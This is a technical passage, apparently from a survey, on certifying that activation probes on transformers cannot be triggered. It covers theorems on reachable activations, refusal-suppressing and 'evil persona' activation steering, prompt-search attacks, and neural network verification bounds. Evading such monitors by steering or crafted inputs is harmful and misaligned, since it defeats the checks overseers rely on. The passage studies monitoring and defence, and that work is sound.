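If f is continuous, g can produce every vector y, whatever weights training has given f. The proof is short. Normalization limits the length of LN(x), so the output of f also has some greatest length M. To get g(x) = y, we need an x that satisfies

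x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a ball to itself has a fixed point, which is the x we need.

The same argument works for all positions in a sequence at once. It also works for RMSNorm, which normalizes without subtracting the mean, because the proof requires only a continuous function with bounded output. A GPT-style block is attention followed by an MLP, each wrapped this way, so a stack of blocks of any depth is also surjective.

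Jiang and Haghtalab also treat components that lack this wrapping. Retention, a simplified attention without softmax, can produce almost every output for all weights except a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero. Softmax attention on its own lacks this guarantee, as does a two-layer MLP with ReLU or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) whose hidden layer is wider than its input. For each, they find a positive-volume set of weights for which a whole region of outputs is unreachable. A layer that normalizes after the addition can't produce every vector either, because normalization fixes the size of its output.

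Suppose a probe reads the residual stream after any block of a GPT-style model, and X allows unrestricted embeddings. For any non-empty region R, some input then drives the activations into R, so the claim is false. Neither retraining the model nor tightening the bound can change that. Averaging over positions doesn't help either, because the attacker can choose the activations at all positions together.

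The result depends on where the probe reads. After normalization, or at the output of a single MLP, activations have bounded length, so no input can reach a high enough threshold. Limiting the size of the embeddings can also make a certificate possible. Jiang and Haghtalab show that a stack of blocks moves the vector at each position by no more than a fixed distance, whatever the input, so an activation can be far from the origin only if its embedding is nearly as far. Token embeddings have a maximum size, so a claim that covers only embeddings up to that size may be true.

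Their abstract describes an "unavoidable vulnerability" to a broad class of attacks. That is too strong for text inputs, because the theorems assume direct control over the embeddings and, as they acknowledge later in the paper, do not directly apply to attacks through prompts. In a demonstration on GPT-2, they used gradient descent to find embeddings, one position at a time, whose final-layer outputs decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. Someone with the model's weights can feed in such embeddings, but a user typing into a chat window can't. A model that accepts images is more exposed, because its image encoder produces vectors that need not match any token.

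### Steered activations and text

Limiting X to prompts removes nearly all of those vectors. A finite vocabulary gives only countably many prompts, and therefore countably many activations, in a space with uncountably many points. Mishra and colleagues use this fact to study activation steering, in which someone with access to a model's internals adds a vector v to its activations while it runs, for example to stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. They prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered activations.

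The proof treats the model's weights Θ as the variable. Take a steered prompt s and an ordinary prompt s′, and consider the squared distance between their activations:

d(Θ) = ‖h(s′; Θ) − h_steered(s; Θ)‖²

If the MLPs use a smooth function such as GELU, d is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. So if the two activations differ at one setting of the weights, they differ at almost all settings. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the chance that any pair's activations coincide is still zero.

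Nikolaou and colleagues had already used this method to prove that, in models without steering, different prompts almost surely produce different activations when the weights are drawn at random. They also proved that a finite number of training steps preserves this property. Mishra and colleagues extend the argument to random steering vectors and to the common kind, which is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. They also show that if someone chooses v to make the activations match another prompt's at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

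For the common kind of steering vector, the proof assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. This assumption looks doubtful because chat software puts the same markers around every prompt, so typical sets violate it. A different choice of weights in the proof might remove the problem.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ values. GPT-2's vocabulary allows more prompts of 4,200 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last-token activation. Mishra and colleagues leave the effects of rounding to future work, though their experiments showed the same pattern in a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

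They ran the experiments on three chat models with at most about a billion parameters, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona. SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at the first position until one matches, then moving to the next. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model then responded as if nobody had steered it.

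SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer prompts by adding the examples of compliance described earlier. In the Llama model, more examples led to more compliance but moved the activations further from the steered ones. Here, text and steering produced similar behaviour through different internal states.

### From a point to a region

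The theorem is of little use for a certificate because it only rules out prompts that land exactly on a particular point, and R has volume. Suppose a probe flags any activation whose first entry exceeds 1, and steering produces the activation (1.5, 0.37). No prompt gives exactly that pair, but a prompt that gave (1.5, 0.38) or (80, −2) would still land in R. Similarly, there are only countably many fractions, and a random real number is almost surely not one, yet every interval contains some.

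The experiments measure distance only to particular steered points. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come to those points in general. Proving a minimum distance would show that no prompt lands in a small ball around each point, but a linear probe flags an unbounded half-space.

The theorem is more useful for judging supposed counterexamples. Steering activations into R does not show that any input in X can drive them there, so the claim about prompts may still be true. A Llama model given extra training against internal perturbations resisted every "Here" attack, but steering succeeded against it 91% of the time.

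Steering and text can still have the same effect on part of a model. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask when a change to an existing token's activation can imitate the addition of a prompt token. Consider one attention head, with all other activations held fixed. The existing token has attention weight a₁ (before softmax divides by the total) and contributes a value vector v₁, and the added token has weight a₂ and value v₂. The head's output stays the same if we replace both with a single token that has

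weight a₁ + a₂ and value (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) / (a₁ + a₂).

Moving the existing token's activation part of the way towards the added token's activation gives the right value. The weight then needs a separate adjustment, which is possible if some direction in activation space changes the weight but not the value.

The match is exact for one attending position and can break down as that position's activation changes. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that the two methods are equivalent across a whole model. The match is also consistent with the non-coincidence theorem, because different residual-stream vectors can produce the same output at one head.

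Zhu and Zhu's construction starts from a prompt token and finds a steering vector. An attacker who wants to enter R through text must instead start with a useful direction and find a prompt that moves the activation along it. Zhu and Zhu's vectors correlate strongly with the usual difference-of-averages vectors, which hints that ordinary steering directions resemble the changes that text makes to a model's activations. That is a reason to search harder for the prompts an attacker would need, but it does not show that they exist.

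The same paper introduces prefix steering, which steers only a short run of tokens starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the entire reply. A claim meant to cover tampering with activations therefore has to include tampering at a single position.

### How far a short prompt can move a model

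Researchers had already used control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with driving a system to a desired state, to study what prompts can reach. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) fixes part of the text and examines which outputs a controller can obtain by adding up to k tokens in front of it. Those outputs form the reachable set for inputs limited to short additions.

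For a single attention head, they prove that a desired output is unreachable if, at any position of the fixed text,

‖y⊥‖ > kγ, where γ = e^α σ M / g.

Here y⊥ is the part of the head's output on the fixed text alone that is perpendicular to the desired output. The added tokens have to cancel it, and each can contribute at most γ. M is the greatest length of an added embedding, σ is the largest factor by which the head's value matrix can stretch a vector, and e^α is the largest attention weight an added token can receive before softmax divides by the total. The fixed tokens have total weight g on the same scale, and a larger g reduces how much each added token can change the output.

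This result can rule out whole regions, which the steering theorem cannot. If it applies to one output, it applies to every output in the same direction and to those in nearby directions. But it weakens quickly as k grows. If the added embeddings can be at least as long as the fixed ones, and there are at least as many added tokens as fixed ones, then kγ is at least the maximum length of y⊥, and this result excludes nothing. It also covers only the attention step, not the residual connection, normalization or MLP.

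The experiments instead identify members of the reachable set by finding prompts that produce them. Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts that would make the true next token the model's most likely one. With at most ten added tokens, they succeeded more than 97% of the time on each of three models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. That target is often easy, because a good model already gives the true next token a high probability. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked highest, they succeeded at least 85% of the time.

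A harder test used targets drawn uniformly from the model's ranking of all tokens by likelihood. On Falcon-7b, prompts of at most ten tokens reached 46% of these targets, and a few tokens were sometimes enough to turn the least likely continuation into the most likely one. Among the targets reached, those with low rankings did not necessarily need longer prompts.

Each success in these experiments on output tokens also shows that a prompt can drive the model's activation into a particular region. A model that always outputs its top choice picks a token when that token's score beats every other token's. Each comparison is linear in the final normalized activation, so the activations that produce a given token form a polytope. On Falcon-7b, prompts of at most ten tokens drove the activation into the target polytope for 46% of randomly chosen targets. The other 54% are undecided, because the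 search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A concept probe's region may be harder to enter, but these results give no reason to assume so without a proof.

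## Computing a bound on the reachable activations

The available methods for bounding a probe's score over a whole input set trade tightness against computing time.

We can compare them on a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1. The activation has two entries,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the probe's score is h₁ + h₂, with a threshold of 2.5. The highest score that any input produces is 2, so it is true that no input triggers the probe. Some of the methods can prove this and others can't.

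| Method | What it keeps track of | Upper bound on the score | Proves the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a range for each number | 4 | no |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | inequalities in terms of the inputs | 3 | no |
| Zonotopes | shared and new error terms | 3 | no |
| Semidefinite relaxation | products of pairs of values | 1 + √2, about 2.41 | yes |
| Linear bounds after one backward step | inputs that might still trigger the probe | 2.4 | yes |
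| Branch and bound, or an exact solver | separate cases for each ReLU | 2 | yes |

### Intervals and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the upper limit uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ range from 0 to 2 and the score is at most 4. No input reaches 4, because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The bound is too high because interval propagation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x₂. The method takes little more computation than running the network, but the error tends to compound from layer to layer.

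Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of such dependencies by putting each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example the upper line is z/2 + 1. The verifier then works backwards from the score, a step known as back-substitution. It replaces each ReLU by its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative, until only the inputs are left:

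h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound is 3.

In a deeper network, the substitution continues layer by layer. For a linear probe, it starts with the probe's weights w and ends with an expression a · x + c. If each input can move by up to ε from a starting point x⁰, the maximum of that expression is a · x⁰ + ε Σ|a_i| + c, which can be computed without a search. Most of the computation goes into finding l and u for every ReLU, because the verifier must repeat the procedure for each hidden unit. Even so, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

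The optimized form, α-CROWN, adjusts every lower slope α by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. This can't improve the upper bound of 3 in the example, because both ReLUs have positive coefficients and the bound uses only their upper lines. It helps with the reverse claim, which needs a lower bound on the score. With α = 1 the score is at least 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0, the true minimum. Every slope in the allowed range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any point and keep the best bound found so far.

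### Zonotopes and semidefinite relaxation

A zonotope describes a set by writing each value as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can serve as the first two symbols here. Each ReLU adds a new symbol for its own error:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₁/2, and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₂/2.

The score becomes x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches CROWN's, but the lower bound is looser than the interval bound, because interval arithmetic keeps ReLU outputs nonnegative. However, a single forward pass gives an over-approximation of the whole activation, so the verifier can check many probes against it without repeating the pass.

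Semidefinite relaxation keeps track of products. A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The verifier builds a matrix whose entries stand for the products of all pairs of values in the network. Requiring the entries to be real products would make the problem hard, so it requires only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex. We can find its answer for the example without a solver. Write s for the score and d for h₁ − h₂. Adding the two equations h₁² = h₁(x₁ + x₂) and h₂² = h₂(x₁ − x₂), then rearranging, gives

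(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

Therefore s is at most x₁ + √2, or about 2.41, which is the best bound the relaxation can give. This bound proves the claim without splitting into cases. The main difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has a row and a column for every value. A single activation with 4,096 entries already requires about 17 million products.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases wherever a bound is too loose. Suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative, h₁ is 0 and the score is just h₂, whose linear bound (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 is at most 2, so this case is finished. If the sum is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the linear bound on the score is still 3. The verifier then splits this case on the sign of x₁ − x₂, which makes the score either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither can exceed 2. Finishing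 the first case early left three cases to check instead of four, and the method depends on such early finishes in large networks.

A version called β-CROWN adds each split's condition to the linear bound with an adjustable multiplier β. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), this avoids solving a separate linear program for every case and lets a graphics processor (GPU) bound thousands of cases together.

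The verifier can also split the inputs, as in the earlier diagonal example. Halving the range of x₂ lowers the linear bound only from 3 to 8/3, so the proof would need further splits. Input splitting suits aircraft controllers with five inputs much better than language models with thousands of numbers per token.

Exact solvers often express the same choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

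These conditions force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0, so a mixed-integer solver finds the true maximum of 2. If δ can take fractional values, the largest possible h is again z/2 + 1, so the solver in effect starts with the linear bound and branches from there.

Combining these ideas has made small networks much easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Reluplex could take several hours on one query about a 300-neuron network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 queries about the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes per query.

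### Starting from the flagged region

A backward method assumes that the activation is in the flagged region and works out which inputs could have put it there. In the example, the probe fires only if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 2.5. By the linear bound, h₁ + h₂ is at most x₁ + 2, so any input that triggers the probe must have x₁ above 0.5. The verifier can discard every other input and compute new bounds for the rest. With x₁ between 0.5 and 1, both ReLU inputs range from −0.5 to 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. Then h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This is below 2.5, so one backward step proves that no input can trigger the probe, which the forward linear bound could not prove.

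CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs while splitting both inputs and neurons, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

For a prompt with listed synonyms, a backward bound could remove words from the list. If only embeddings in a certain region can trigger the probe, the verifier can drop every listed word outside that region and repeat the calculation with a smaller input set. A backward bound can't help with unrestricted embeddings, where Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem implies that the claim is usually false.

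### Why some cases stay hard

The Reluplex paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and one of the competition's benchmarks shows where the difficulty comes from. Edoardo Manino, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, built the benchmark from 3-SAT logic puzzles. Each asks for true or false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause has a form such as "A or B or not C".

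The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. We can write the example clause as ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 for every other combination of true and false. One output can be 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, and another can measure how far the inputs are from 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. These two conditions define a polytope, which is the probe's flagged region. A verifier that was fast on every such query could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

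The networks in this benchmark have only one hidden layer, like the MLP in a transformer, so the same construction works in a transformer with ReLUs, no normalization, and attention that adds nothing. Attention therefore can't make the worst case easier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin state that verification is at least as hard for smooth activation functions as for ReLUs, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the theorem they cite concerns training. By their account, then, the exact difficulty of verification for smooth activation functions remains open.

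These results describe the worst case. A trained model might be much easier to verify than a network built to encode a puzzle, or it might be impractical to verify for an ordinary reason, such as needing too much memory.

### Products of queries and keys

A ReLU has a single input, so two lines are enough to bound it, but attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both change with the prompt. The score between two positions is a sum of products qk, where q is an entry of the query vector at one position and k is the corresponding entry of the key vector at the other.

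Suppose q ranges from l_q to u_q and k from l_k to u_k. Since q − l_q and k − l_k can't be negative, neither can their product. Multiplying it out gives a flat lower bound:

qk ≥ l_k q + l_q k − l_q l_k.

The same argument with u_q − q and u_k − k gives another:

qk ≥ u_k q + u_q k − u_q u_k.

Upper bounds follow in the same way. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the lower bounds on their product are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1. When q and k are both 1, the product is 1 and the bounds are −3 and 1. When both are −1, the product is also 1, but the bounds are 1 and −3. The better bound depends on which input matters for the proof.

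In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues built an early transformer verifier that always used the bound from the lower corner. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, point out that both bounds, and any weighted mix of them, have the same average error over the box. Average error is a poor guide anyway, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the input with the worst score. They therefore tune the mix for each product by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes.

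They also try planes tangent to a curved lower bound, which for the box above is (q + k)²/2 − 1. Algebra shows that for each of these planes, some mix of the two flat bounds is at least as tight everywhere in the box. This is consistent with the experiments, where the mixes had the larger average result in all 18 settings.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reach the same mixes by another route. Call the two lower bounds L₁ and L₂. The larger of them is the tightest choice at each point, but it has a fold where they cross. Liu and colleagues write it as

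max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

and replace the ReLU by a line of slope α, which gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. This lets them borrow methods for choosing α from work on ordinary ReLU networks.

One of the paper's two versions searches for good values of α with a standard optimizer. The other sets α to 1 if the range of L₂ − L₁ extends further above zero than below, and to 0 if it extends further below. But the paper's formulas imply that this range always extends equally far in both directions, by the width of q's range times the width of k's. Neither condition is ever met, so any gains from this version probably depend on how the program breaks ties or rounds its numbers.

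### How much the 2026 methods gain

Both groups tested classifiers that judge whether a review is positive. They measured the certified radius, which is the furthest one word's embedding could move with the classification still provably unchanged.

Huang and colleagues used models with one to three attention layers. Their mixes increased the average radius by between 0.3% and 10%, and a single check on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for Shi's method. They claim in their introduction that they can verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. Their experiments show only that they got a better result than Shi's method in more than 85% of cases, which is a weaker claim.

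Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The gain was small or absent with one layer and grew with depth. In the best six-layer cases, the optimized version certified a radius 3.6 times as large as Shi's method did, and the rule-based version certified one 1.8 times as large. These figures are not comparable with Huang and colleagues' results, which are averages. The optimized version took 11 to 16 minutes on average to find a radius for a six-layer model, compared with about 10 seconds for Shi's method.

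A larger radius is a fair measure of a tighter bound, but we can infer little about text from it because of the embedding gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their verifier with boxes around real words.

### Softmax, normalization and smooth functions

Attention applies softmax to the scores, exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential function curves upwards, so a line joining two points on it is an upper bound between those points, and a tangent is a lower bound. The same method bounds the reciprocal of a positive number. A verifier can combine these bounds and handle the remaining multiplication as it does the query-key product.

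At each step, the bounds can lose the constraint that attention weights sum to one. Suppose a position attends to two tokens whose scores each range from −1 to 1. Each weight is then between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens contribute the value 1, the output is exactly 1, but bounding the weights separately allows an output as high as 1.76. Huang and colleagues note that their method could be combined with tighter bounds that other researchers have found for softmax as a whole. The weights then multiply value vectors that also depend on the prompt, so the verifier has to bound a second set of products.

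Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of the activation's entries. If the bounds are loose enough to include an activation whose entries are all nearly equal, the divisor can be close to zero and the bound on the result becomes very large. The verifier can instead use the fact that normalization fixes the length of the vector. With 4,096 entries, this limits the size of each entry to 64 before the learned rescaling, which is still loose because the typical size is about 1.

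Current experiments often avoid this problem by changing the model. Liu and colleagues' standard models omit layer normalization's division by the standard deviation. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalization, which is linear after training because it divides by fixed constants. Results from these models may not hold for a language model with ordinary layer normalization in every block.

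Smooth activation functions also need their own upper and lower bounding lines. Zhang and colleagues showed how to choose them for sigmoid and tanh, which curve upwards below zero and downwards above it. If the input range includes both sides of zero, the upper line starts on the curve at the left end of the range and touches it again further right. GELU, which is common in language models, needs more cases because it curves upwards in the middle and downwards on both sides. Branch and bound is also less effective for smooth functions, because splitting one only makes each piece closer to a line, whereas a ReLU split at zero is exactly linear on each side.

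### What current tools can handle

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines optimized linear bounds with branch and bound and has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. In the main track of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries with a proof or a counterexample. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

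A program can score highly overall and still leave many difficult cases unsettled. One new benchmark has 60 queries about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and deliberately includes many slow ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, because a program can contain bugs even when its method is sound. They recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN.

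A large network can be manageable to verify when very little of its input changes. The largest network in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and no attention. In some of its queries, only one pixel can change. Another benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer components, but only five numbers in the input can vary. Two tools settled 20 of its 21 queries in 2026.

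The dedicated transformer benchmark is much smaller. It contains two vision transformers, with two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model behind the harm probes in the running example, has about 100,000 times as many parameters. For text, the competition uses Casadio and colleagues' sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters. Work on larger models is under way, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers aimed at large GPT models.

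Memory is one obstacle to computing bounds for larger models. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted α,β-CROWN to divide its work between two GPUs, using techniques already common in training large models. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds. It cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a very wide network, but they had to use intervals for some of the hidden units. This had a negligible effect on the final bounds for a two-layer network. On a six-layer network it moved them by as much as 792, which left them sound but far too loose to be useful.

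Their other technique divides only the stored weights and assembles one layer's weights at a time. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. It also ran correctly on one of the competition's vision transformers. But it saved almost no memory during branch and bound, because the adjustable slopes took up most of it. On one network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes.

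Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore want to divide the slopes next. Attention would add many more slopes if every query-key product had its own adjustable mix. A 100-token prompt in LLaMA-3.1-8B involves about 660 million such products, and each needs an upper and a lower bound, even before the verifier splits the problem into cases.

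## How loose the bounds become in real transformers

Even when a verifier has enough memory to finish, its bound may be too loose to prove a true claim. Measuring how loose the bound is requires the true worst case, which is hard to find in a trained language model. Two studies from the second half of 2026 compared bounds inside GPT-2 with worst cases that the researchers computed exactly or searched for.

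### One attention head

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and each head adds a vector y to the residual stream. A linear probe with weight vector w therefore has a term w · y in its score for each head, and bounding that term for a single head is a natural first test. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, ran this test on all 144 heads with five short prompts.

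A head reads token vectors that have already passed through layer normalization. Ataei let each of these vectors move in any direction by up to a fixed percentage of its length, then bounded the head's output along one direction. In place of a probe's weights, Ataei used the direction of the head's own output on the unchanged prompt. The relative gap measures how far a bound overshoots:

(bound − highest reachable value) / (highest reachable value − lowest reachable value).

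Suppose the head's term can range from 1 to 2. With a relative gap of 0.1, the verifier reports a maximum of 2.1, and with a gap of 7, it reports 9. The table gives median gaps at the fifth token of each prompt, where the head reads five tokens. No one knows the exact maximum when all five tokens can move, so Ataei used the best value from repeated searches. The same kind of search found the exact maximum in every case where Ataei could compute that maximum.

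| Radius, as a share of token length | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

Interval bounds are useless at every radius. CROWN is serviceable at a radius of 0.1%, but at 1% it typically overshoots by more than twice the distance the output can move. Ataei's certificate, a semidefinite relaxation of the whole head with extra constraints for softmax, was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons. It took a median of 22 seconds per head, compared with about 0.02 seconds for CROWN.

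The gaps widen with the radius because attention weights are highly sensitive to small changes. Ataei's bounds allow the most changeable weight in a typical head to vary by a factor of about 1.3 at a radius of 0.1% and about 14 at 1%.

### When both tokens can change

The token at the reading position supplies the query, and each token that it reads supplies a key. If the query stays fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute. The head's output along the chosen direction is a weighted average of values v_j, with weights proportional to exp(s_j), where s_j is the attention score of token j. This average exceeds a number λ exactly when

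Σ_j exp(s_j) (v_j − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately and add the results without loosening the bound. It can then search for the λ at which the total is zero.

The same method works for lists of synonyms. For the earlier request with 40 replaceable words and about 10²⁸ versions, the verifier needs only 200 candidate scores. If the query word has alternatives too, the verifier repeats the calculation for each one. The method is exact only for a single head in the first layer. In later layers every activation depends on all the words, so the tokens no longer vary separately. Even in the first layer, adding the exact maxima of 12 heads can overstate a probe's score, because different heads may peak on different rewordings.

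Letting the query move along with the keys makes bounds much looser. At a radius of 1%, CROWN's median gap is 0.113 with a fixed query and 2.17 with a moving one. When both move, the attention score contains a product uᵀMv, where u and v are the changes to the query and key tokens and the matrix M comes from the head's weights.

Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if each entry of u and v has its own range. The product is largest when every entry is at one end of its range, so the problem is to choose between two values for each entry. With a suitable M, this becomes the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard: divide a graph's points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The worst case is also hard to approximate. When the score between the two tokens can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method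 can always get within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

These theorems are about specially built heads whose tokens vary in boxes. Ataei leaves open the general case of balls, which the GPT-2 experiments use. Trained heads may also be easier than the specially built ones. On one prompt at a radius of 1%, splitting the problem into cases and solving 24 relaxations per head cut the median gap from 0.087 to 0.020.

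### Worst cases that cannot happen together

CROWN's bounds are loose mainly because it bounds each operation separately, and better slopes can't fix that. For example, if (δ₁, δ₂) can be any point in a disc of radius 1, the maximum of δ₁² + δ₂² is 1. A verifier that handles one operation at a time needs a straight line above each square. Since δ₁ ranges from −1 to 1, the best line above δ₁² is the constant 1, and the same holds for δ₂², so the verifier's bound is 2. The sum could only reach 2 if δ₁ and δ₂ were each 1 or −1 at the same time, and no such point lies in the disc.

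We can work out the loss in general. Let δ be the change to the input, and suppose that a quantity is a sum of curved terms, one for each operation o:

Ψ(δ) = ½ Σ_o κ_o (g_o · δ)², with every κ_o ≥ 0.

Here g_o · δ is the change in the operation's input, and κ_o measures how sharply the operation curves. If we collect the terms in the matrix A = Σ_o κ_o g_o g_oᵀ, the sum becomes ½ δᵀAδ. When δ can be any vector of length up to ρ, the true maximum is

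½ ρ² λ_max(A),

where λ_max(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. The maximum occurs when δ points along the matching eigenvector.

Now bound each term by a straight line. The input g_o · δ ranges from −ρ‖g_o‖ to ρ‖g_o‖, and at both ends the term equals ½ κ_o ρ² ‖g_o‖². A line that lies above both ends is at least this high in the middle. The unchanged input, δ = 0, is in the middle of every range at once. At that point the lines add up to at least

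½ ρ² Σ_o κ_o ‖g_o‖² = ½ ρ² tr(A),

where tr(A), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. The final bound can't be lower than this, so it exceeds the true maximum by a factor of at least tr(A) / λ_max(A). The factor is 1 if every operation responds to the same direction of change. If they respond equally to many directions, it equals the number of directions.

This argument does not depend on the slopes of the lines. In Ataei's tests on one prompt, varying α-CROWN's slope optimization between 20 and 500 rounds changed the ratio of its median gap to the certificate's by less than 0.1%.

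Layer normalization is an extreme case. It computes the variance of an activation's d entries, and the part of the variance that is quadratic in δ responds equally to every direction except the one that raises all entries by the same amount. This gives d − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, so the factor is 767 in GPT-2 small, where d is 768. For a model with 4,096 entries that normalizes without subtracting the mean, the factor is 4,096.

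The factor depends heavily on the shape of the input set. If each entry can instead move independently by up to ε, half the entries can rise while the other half fall, which makes the quadratic part ε². Bounding one entry at a time gives almost 4ε², so the factor is about 4 instead of 767. In a ball, a long move in one direction leaves no room for moves in others, but a verifier that bounds each entry separately does not account for this limit.

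Ataei also measured the effect in whole GPT-2 blocks. Near a given prompt, a linear function approximates the block, and the remainder is the difference between the two. Ataei moved one token by up to 0.2% of its length and predicted how much operation-by-operation bounds would overstate the largest remainder. Across 132 cases, the predicted factor had a median of 140 and ranged from 33 to 722. The eigenvalue effect contributes a median factor of 11. Most of the rest arises because the separate bounds don't let upward and downward curves cancel and treat the two inputs of a product as if both could reach their maximum at the same time.

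CROWN's actual bounds were even looser than predicted, by a factor of 1.26 to 2.34 at radii up to 0.1%. All these factors apply to the remainder, not to the block's whole output. At a very small radius the linear part dominates, so overstating the remainder by a factor of 140 may barely change the total. But the remainder grows with the square of the radius, so the overstatement soon matters as the input set expands.

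### Going past the first layer

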